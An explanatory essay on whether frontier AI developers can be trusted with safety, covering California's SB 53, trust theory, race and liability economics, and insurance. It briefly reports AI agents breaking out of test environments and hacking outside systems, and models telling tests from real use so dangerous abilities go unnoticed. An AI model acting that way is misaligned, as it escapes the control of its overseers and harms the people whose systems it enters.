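# Whether large technology companies can be trusted to develop safe AI, and why governments are setting legal limits for them

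## What does it mean to trust a company with AI safety?

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. For the most part, they also decide how safe those systems have to be before anyone uses them. Whether they deserve that much discretion has become a political question in Europe and the United States, and legislators have begun to limit that discretion by law. The question is hard to answer because "safe" and "trust" can each mean several things.

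### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, program, answer questions or operate a computer. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

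In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), quoted on the website Xira, Markus Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a very capable one whose abilities might be enough to put the public in serious danger. A legislature would struggle to use that test, since nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, usually known as SB 53, uses the amount of computation instead. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability. The legislators conceded in the preamble that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic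 risks too, and they told a state department to review the definitions every year.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. There are few of them because the work is so expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. California applies its strictest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that this covers five to eight companies. The most important companies here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train strong models and often publish them for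 anyone to download, but the argument over trust has mostly been about the American companies.

These companies make many safety decisions while developing a single model. Before and during training, the developer chooses which dangerous abilities to look for, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and what result would count as alarming. If a result is alarming, the developer decides whether to stop training or continue with extra precautions. It also decides whether its own staff may use the model in the meantime, which outsiders may never hear about. Then it chooses a release date and safeguards, and decides how much of all this to tell the public.

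Many developers publish a safety framework that describes how they will make these choices. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. Even where a law now requires a framework, the company can still be left to decide what it contains. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans that it makes developers publish.

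AI developers do invite independent bodies, such as METR and Apollo Research, to test their models or audit their safety practices. But where no law requires outside evaluation or disclosure, the company picks the evaluator, sets the terms of access, and decides whether to disclose dangerous behavior by its models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that the public has to hope companies will disclose such behavior in frontier models.

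A developer also cannot rely on test results alone to decide whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. The company must therefore make the decision under uncertainty, and it stands to earn money if it releases the model.

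### What "safe" covers

One kind of AI safety is preventing people from misusing models. A model that explains biology well may also help someone who wants to build a weapon, and a model that writes good code can write malicious code. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. By then, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations.

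A different problem arises when a system acts outside its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the extreme case in which nobody controls a system and there is no clear way to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that, but their evidence ended in December 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, recounts reports from the following summer of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) breaking out of their test environments and hacking outside systems. Whether or not these break-ins meet the strict definition, the agents acted on other people's computers in ways their developers had not authorised.

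Another concern is everyday harm to users. A survey of American company law by Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, lists class actions and government suits that accuse AI developers of launching defective products that induced violence, suicides and addiction. These are allegations, and the survey does not report how many of the suits have succeeded. The alleged harm builds up one person at a time, without a single disaster to investigate.

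The distinction matters because a rule aimed at one kind of harm can miss another. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that encouraged one vulnerable user after another to self-harm would fall outside that definition, however many users it hurt. Below, "safety" means protection against all three kinds of harm, but most of the evidence and most of the new frontier laws concern misuse and control. Wider effects, such as those on jobs, are a separate matter because no company can resolve them by testing a model more carefully.

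### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines trust as an attitude people have towards those they hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property of the one they trust. People who trust also make themselves vulnerable to some degree, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes this vulnerability in its first rough definition of trust.

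Public trust in a company may not match how trustworthy it is. People may trust a reckless company with a charming chief executive, or distrust a careful one because they dislike the whole industry. Opinion polls measure only public trust. They can explain why politicians act, but a poll in which most people distrust AI companies is weak evidence that the companies are unreliable.

So what would make a company trustworthy? A much-cited answer comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, broke trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity: competence in the relevant field, wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. They built the model for relations at work, and researchers have gone on using it there. Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust,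 and Trustworthiness*, for example, applied it to how employees see their supervisors. An employee can watch a supervisor every day, which the public cannot do with an AI developer, so the model carries over only in part. It is still a good way of taking the word "trust" apart. Applied to frontier developers it gives three questions:

- Does the company mean well?
- Is it competent to make these systems safe?
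- Will it keep to its word when that is costly?

The last of these is narrower than integrity in the original model, and the case for legal limits mostly depends on it. It is also the hardest to answer in advance. What companies publish, whom they hire and how their models behave provide regular evidence about their motives and skill. But evidence about whether a company will keep a promise when doing so is hard appears only when that situation arises. Its record of keeping easy promises is rather weak evidence that it will keep a hard one.

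Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Even if Anthropic was sincere both in making the pledge and in explaining its withdrawal, a legislator who had decided that no law was needed because the most cautious company had already bound itself would have been left with neither a law nor a pledge. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the change was open and perhaps even wise, since a careful company that falls far behind loses its influence over careless ones. They may be right, but this defends the company's motives and judgement, and the pledge was meant to hold even if that judgement changed.

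Conversely, a company with no particular concern for anyone can be quite reliable if it would lose more by breaking its word than by keeping it. An airline passenger relies on inspections, licences and the airline's interest in avoiding a crash, whether or not the airline cares about her, and most of the time this works.

The philosopher D'Cruz (2020) notes that trust often involves one party trusting another in a particular domain, and suggests that distrust may work the same way. A person can consistently trust Google to keep an email account running and doubt that it should decide alone when to stop training a dangerous model. This limited kind of doubt is the one that matters here, and it does not require believing that the people running these companies are villains.

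### From promises to legal limits

Self-regulation means that companies set, apply and enforce their own safety rules. They usually do this through voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no authority can enforce on the basis of the promise alone. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish findings without the companies' editorial control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. If either company changes its mind, no regulator can order it to grant that access just because it made the promise. A critic of early White House commitments, writing in Tech Policy Press, called a pledge without penalties or a watchdog "nothing more than a handshake agreement". However, Fontenot and colleagues list suits against AI developers for misleading customers and investors about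 risks, so a promise that was false when made may still end up in court.

A binding rule is a legal duty or limit backed by a penalty or an order. Some laws combine binding rules with self-regulation. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their safety frameworks, but the companies write those frameworks themselves. A developer that loosens its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rules, but it leaves the company free to weaken them. Another hybrid is supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body governs its members and a federal agency oversees that body. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recommends this approach for AI, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority already governs American brokers this way.

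Legal limits on frontier developers can take four forms, which differ in how much they rely on trusting the company. The mildest is a duty to disclose. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Disclosure gives outsiders information to judge the company by, but they still depend on the company to notice the problem and describe it honestly.

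Requiring outside checks reduces that dependence because someone other than the company looks at the evidence, but it is also more contentious. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, and legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. Illinois did include annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules.

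A ban takes a decision away from the company. A legislature could, for example, forbid the release of any model that gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, whatever the developer thinks of its safeguards. SB 53 has a much narrower ban, on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leaves the decision to release with the developer. A broader ban is difficult because somebody has to specify in advance what is too dangerous, and the tests are still poor.

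A power to halt lets an authority decide case by case whether to order a company to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Such a power requires the least trust in the company, but it depends on the milder duties, because officials can't act on an incident they don't know about.

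In early December 2026 all of these arrangements exist, though some have not yet been put into practice. Several leading companies say they want regulation, and Lawfare notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for it. The US federal government relies on pledges, chiefly an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Binding law has come from US states and the European Union. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of the developers, name OpenAI,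 Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to rules in both California and the European Union. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Tam also lists Illinois and, more narrowly, Connecticut. Congress has several bills before it but has enacted none. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

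## Why might a company that wants safety still cut it?

Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it dropped its pause pledge, which would not surprise economists. A company can sincerely want safe models and still test them less than its own staff would like, because of who bears the losses from accidents and what its rivals do while it tests. The companies have known about this for years. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that competitive pressure could cause AI developers to under-invest in safety. Economists have several arguments for why this happens, but the arguments rest on different premises, and some fit today's frontier developers much better than others.

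### When other people bear the loss

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, illustrate this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* with a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault. A brake failure can kill pedestrians as well as the customer driving the car. Carmakers lose sales when they hurt their customers, but they lose less when they hurt strangers, unless a court or a regulator makes them pay.

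To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frontier developer has a new model ready. Another six months of testing would cost it $5 billion and lower the chance of a disastrous accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost other people $1 trillion, so the delay would save society an expected $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). That is more than the $5 billion the delay would cost, so the developer ought to wait.

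Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could delay a model's release to cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. The delay would cost $5 billion. If the accident happened and a court ordered the developer to pay for everything, it would go bankrupt. Its owners would lose $100 billion, but not the other $900 billion, because the company doesn't have it. Cutting the risk is therefore worth 1% of $100 billion to them, or $1 billion. That is less than the delay would cost, so they release the model without waiting.

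Legal scholars call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court would order it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. His example of a company is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant which could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, credit the first analyses to Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984) and Shavell.

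Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss to other people. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, which means the company should keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral company with assets of only y will minimise x + p(x)y instead. If y is smaller than L, it stops spending too early, and if y is small enough, it takes no care at all.

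So the argument fails for a company with enough to lose. In the example, the developer would choose to wait if it were worth more than $500 billion, since 1% of that is $5 billion. The legal rule matters as well. These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. Shavell showed that the problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care frees the company from liability altogether. If the courts regarded skipping the six months as negligent, waiting would remove the whole 2% chance of ruin for the developer, and it would wait once it was worth more than $250 billion. (Lawmakers can also require companies to hold minimum assets or liability insurance, remedies that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed.)

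*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. Trout favours compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says his employer did not fund the research. He considered which developers could survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and would have no trouble. Many of the start-ups would plausibly fail. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, or their investors might abandon them. Trout concluded that developers being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work.

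His company figures date from mid-2025, and the large start-ups have grown a great deal since. But $20 billion is a fiftieth of the trillion-dollar loss in the example, which would exceed even Alphabet's net assets as he described them. Whether the judgment-proof problem matters therefore depends mostly on the size of the accident. Governments may make the problem worse, because they cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail after a disaster, and a company that expects a rescue has even less to fear.

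The example also leaves out conscience. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not believe it. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The $100 billion developer would wait if it counted each dollar of harm it could not pay for as a loss of about 45 cents of its own money. That is a lot to ask of a company, but not unthinkable for one whose founders say they started it for the sake of safety.

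### When a rival can release first

A developer that wants safety still has to consider what delaying a release would achieve. If its customers switch to a rival's model that had no extra testing, the delay may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it much. A column in Financial Express illustrates this with OpenAI considering six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google continue at full speed. None of these companies wants to be the only one to slow down, though all of them may prefer a slower industry.

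In a simple game that models this problem, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to delay a release for safety work or rush it. The payoffs below are invented and are in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 0.5, 0.5 | −4, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to delay, A earns $0.5 billion by delaying too and $5 billion by rushing. If A expects B to rush, A loses $4 billion by delaying and breaks even by rushing. A should therefore rush in either case. B reasons the same way, so both rush and earn nothing, although each would have earned $0.5 billion if both had delayed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing to delay does not help, because if one company keeps the agreement, the other earns $4.5 billion more by breaking it.

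A rule that binds both companies would move each from 0 to 0.5, so a company can sincerely ask for a law requiring what it would not do alone. Each would still be tempted to cheat, so the expected penalty has to be more than $4.5 billion. If the regulator catches half of the cheats, the fine has to be more than $9 billion.

The result changes if a company that rushes alone gains only $0.3 billion, perhaps because customers distrust a hurried model or because the rival soon catches up. If A expects B to delay, it now does better by delaying too ($0.5 billion against $0.3 billion). If it expects B to rush, it should still rush. It is now stable for both companies to delay, because neither gains by rushing alone, but it is also stable for both to rush. Which outcome they reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks that B will delay with probability p, it expects 0.5p − 4(1 −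 p) from delaying and 0.3p from rushing. Delaying is therefore better only if A is more than roughly 95% confident that its competitor will delay.

A much weaker rule would be enough in this version. With a guaranteed $2 billion fine for rushing, each company would need to be only 48% confident that the other was waiting, down from 95%. The same fine would change nothing in the original game. Regular inspections might even be enough without a fine, if they convinced each company that the other was waiting.

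The condition on p comes from Askell and colleagues, who use it to identify five things that make cooperation easier. In this game, it helps if the companies trust each other more (a higher p), if they gain more when both wait (the 0.5), if a company loses less by waiting alone (the −4), if it gains less by rushing alone (the 5 or the 0.3), and if both do worse when both rush (the 0). Some of the others can matter more than trust. If waiting alone cost only $0.2 billion in the second version, each company would need no more than even odds that the other would wait.

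Which of the two games the companies are in depends on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues say they assume there is one, and that they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, not making a prediction. The first company to market can win customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and can get hold of scarce chips and researchers. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some of the business literature finds that latecomers often do better.

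Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust early and punish cheating later. A single-round game therefore probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Askell and colleagues note an exception in a footnote. If AI progress became so fast that one lead could settle everything, the companies would be back in something close to a single round, with no later chance to punish cheating. In another respect, their simplified account makes cooperation look easier than it is. Companies can cut safety work gradually, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have done so or exactly when the breach began, which makes a broken agreement hard to punish.

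### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If μ is large, ability decides the race and skipping precautions gains little, but if μ is small, a team that skips them can overtake a more able one.

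The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Unlike the $100 billion developer, these teams cannot escape the losses from an accident through bankruptcy. They still cut corners, even though they lose everything in a disaster.

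Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is more than 1.

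Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know no one's ability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

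More hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does. Less obviously, information about the teams' abilities can also lead them to take risks. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by being reckless. When everyone's ability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to take risks to stay in front when a rival is close behind.

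There are exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Where ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone's ability to be public than for each team to know only its own. The risk of disaster is never higher when teams know nobody's ability, including their own, than in the other two cases.

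The case without information is also a good argument for a common rule. Since all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n whether they are all careful or all reckless, so none of them gains from the risk they take. A legal minimum for s would remove much of the danger without changing any team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict Askell and colleagues on information, since the latter want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other. I think they mostly don't conflict, because they are writing about different kinds of information.

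A company has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is only weeks behind, and reason to relax when it learns that the rival is still running safety tests. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every release, so they reveal more to each other about what their models can do than about how much safety testing they skipped.

The model assumes that some company eventually wins the race, but Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development could be a perpetual race in which companies just try to stay ahead. Companies would still feel pressure to hurry, especially if they were close rivals, but one that lost a round could recover in the next. No one has measured μ or e for the real industry, so the percentages in the table show which way the risk moves in the model and are not forecasts.

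### Safety that rivals can share and buyers cannot see

Competition also weakens safety research. Suppose a new method for controlling AI agents would cost $2 billion to develop and would save each of five companies $1 billion. Together they would save $5 billion, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $1 billion. Each would rather wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. Trout argues that basic safety research fits this description, because most of the cost comes at the start and the results are ideas, which spread easily. Companies have less reason to hold back on small improvements to methods they already use in their own products.

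Companies can also free-ride on their competitors' reputation for safety. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. A serious AI accident could turn them against every AI developer. All developers therefore have a reason to want a safe industry, but a company that cuts safety still benefits from the good reputation that its competitors' spending on safety maintains.

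Customers may not reward a careful company, because they can't tell which companies are careful. The economist George Akerlof made the classic version of this argument in 1970, about used cars. Suppose half of the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so a buyer will offer no more than the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $9,000, they withdraw from the market, leaving only bad cars, and the price falls to $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though some buyers would pay a fair price for one.

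A developer that spends an extra $1 billion on safety can't charge more for its model if buyers can't tell it from a cheaper, more dangerous one. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't check for themselves. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor plan for buyers if the first accident might be catastrophic.

AI differs from used cars in two ways. First, the seller may not know the product's quality either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and Askell and colleagues note that an overconfident developer may release a dangerous model in good faith. Second, buyers may not care about risks to other people. A bank that licenses a model wants it to get the bank's accounts right, but has much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen. For risks like that, officials, rather than buyers, need to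 see how safe the model is.

Officials may be unable to check whether a model is safe even if the company shows them everything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a trade secret, but it is a simple statistical model, and if a court forced the company to disclose it, the court could have it checked. Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's internals and training records would not be enough, because frontier models can distinguish tests from real use. His comparison covers only six cases, which he rated alone, and he offers its patterns as hypotheses. If he is right, a law that relies on disclosure alone would not let officials confirm that a frontier model is safe.

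The argument fails where buyers can judge for themselves. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, and that reviewers complain loudly about bad code. Business customers have more trouble foreseeing what a model will do once it runs throughout their company, but some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI faults, which gives the insurers a reason to check the models. Users may not notice other harms at all, such as a chatbot gradually reinforcing their delusions.

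### How much of this has anyone measured?

The judgment-proof problem has the best evidence, though not from AI. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage find strong signs that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm. Other studies he cites find more workplace injuries or less safe products at companies in financial trouble. That may matter for AI start-ups that lose money quickly. The owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets, so a company that mainly fears being ruined by an accident may be very careful, but one that mainly fears running out of money will be even less careful than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because falling behind threatens them more immediately than a rare disaster does.

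The evidence that competition reduces safety is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries, where there is less competition, invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't generally cut safety to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, competition is dangerous mainly where those pressures are missing.

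There is little evidence about frontier AI itself. Trout cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. He takes this as a sign that the industry under-invests. It may be, but the survey measures opinion, and specialists in most fields would like to see more research. He also cites press reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These show that some companies cut corners, but not how much competition had to do with it.

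Safety can also be profitable. A model that makes things up is hard to sell to a bank, so a developer that solved the problem would have a large advantage over its competitors. Training models on people's judgements of their answers makes them better behaved and more useful, and companies have put great effort into refining this training. When buyers can tell which models are safer and can easily switch, companies may compete on safety, and in theory they can even spend too much on it. Competition probably does more good than harm for common faults that annoy paying customers.

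Customer demand does not push companies to prevent rare disasters that harm strangers. A company can go for years without one whether or not it has taken precautions, and customers will see no difference in the product. Most of the economic reasons for cutting safety apply fully to these risks, which are also the ones that laws such as SB 53 mainly address.

These risks are the hardest to estimate, and whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the estimate. If the six-month delay lowered the chance of the trillion-dollar accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would save society an expected $1 billion but cost $5 billion. The developer would release the model for the same selfish reasons as before, but in this case releasing it would be the right decision, and a law that forced it to wait would do more harm than good.

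## What could keep companies safe without a law?

A badly judged law can do harm, so it matters how careful the companies would be without one. Customers, courts and insurers can all punish carelessness. The companies also know their own systems better than any official, and two of them have unusual boards that should make it easier to put safety ahead of profit.

### Customers and a shared reputation

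Frontier developers sell much of their output to other businesses, which are harder to fool than the general public. Anthropic reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Customers of that size employ lawyers and security staff. They can ask for evidence about a model before they sign and take their business to a rival.

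Customers also react quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and it struggled against OpenAI and other rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the prospectus, attributes this largely to a period of lower quality in its models. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's new model impressed people. But these customers were judging how well the models worked for them, not whether they were safe for other people.

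Defenders of the companies can answer that concern for reputation discourages harms that customers overlook. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, whoever owned them. Investors value frontier developers highly because they expect growth, which a public backlash could stop. Each developer therefore has a reason to put pressure on careless rivals.

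An industry that fears for its reputation may also hide its faults. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle before the public heard more. The same industry went on to build an unusually effective safety body, so concern for reputation can also improve safety. But unless outsiders can check, a company can protect its reputation by looking safe without being safe.

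### Courts and insurers

Courts can punish a careless developer under ordinary liability law, without new legislation on AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. By the end of that year the company had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others. Bad publicity and political pressure probably contributed to both decisions.

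Liability also lets the company choose its own precautions. A regulator has to decide in advance what a developer should do, whereas a court decides afterwards what went wrong and who should pay. If a developer finds a cheaper way to prevent the same harm, it can switch without waiting for approval.

Under liability law, somebody has to be hurt first and then prove who did it. Trout notes that this works badly for harms that are spread thinly over many people, take years to appear, or have no clear chain of causes. The victims of an engineered disease might never learn that its maker had used a chatbot, let alone show that he would have failed without it. Even with proof, the judgment-proof problem limits what a court could collect after the largest disasters.

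Insurance could help keep companies safe, because an insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reasons to prevent them. It can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and they lobbied the government to require airbags. Insurers that cover hacking often require stronger login security before they sell a policy.

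But insured people also have less reason to be careful, since someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of it among insured drivers. He also cites cases of insurers reducing their costs in ways that helped nobody else, such as coaching employers on how to avoid being sued for discrimination rather than how to avoid discriminating.

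Trout tried to work out when insurers do more good than harm. They can help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for everyday faults. They try harder to prevent losses when they cover a few large clients for large sums, because learning the risks from a disaster would be too expensive. Nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, who share the losses and so have reason to watch each other.

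Whether insurers encourage safety also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an insurer saves money by preventing accidents. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping clients bury evidence. Courts also often compare a client's behaviour with industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep the industry's standards low.

Few of the favourable conditions hold for frontier AI. Developers' existing insurance policies probably cover most everyday faults, but Trout is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers, he thinks a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects that nobody would offer cover much above $500 million. The largest technology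 companies would then probably insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to make demands on their parent companies.

His remedy is to require frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and to ban them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. He would encourage them to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover if they did not. This may be a good idea, but it is a binding rule, so the most promising kind of insurance for frontier AI supports the case for passing a law.

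Even then, the premium alone would not make developers much more careful. In the earlier example, a $5 billion delay lowered the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. With $2 billion of cover, that would cut the insurer's expected payout from $40 million to $20 million, so the developer would save about $20 million on its premium. If the insurer waived the full 10% premium, the developer would still save only $200 million, far less than the delay would cost. The insurer would have real influence only because it could refuse cover. Without cover, under Trout's rule, the company could not legally operate, so it would have to meet the insurer's conditions. To set sensible conditions, the insurer would have to understand frontier models, and Trout concedes that nearly everyone who does works for the developers.

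### The people who know the systems best

This concentration of expertise is an argument for leaving safety to the companies. AI safety is a very young science. Trout traces research on how to control untrustworthy models and how to test models for dangerous abilities to papers from only the past few years. A legislature that had written detailed testing rules in 2022 would have missed most of what developers now test for, and might not have updated the rules yet. A developer that discovers a new problem can change its own rules within days. Some developers also paused training in 2026 without a legal order.

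However, a developer can be the best judge of how risky its model is and still be the wrong party to decide how much risk strangers should bear. Its engineers may know that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster without knowing whether everybody else finds that risk acceptable.

Even careful and well-meaning experts can be dangerous if each can act alone. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five companies has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one company releases it. With ten companies, the chance is 40%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

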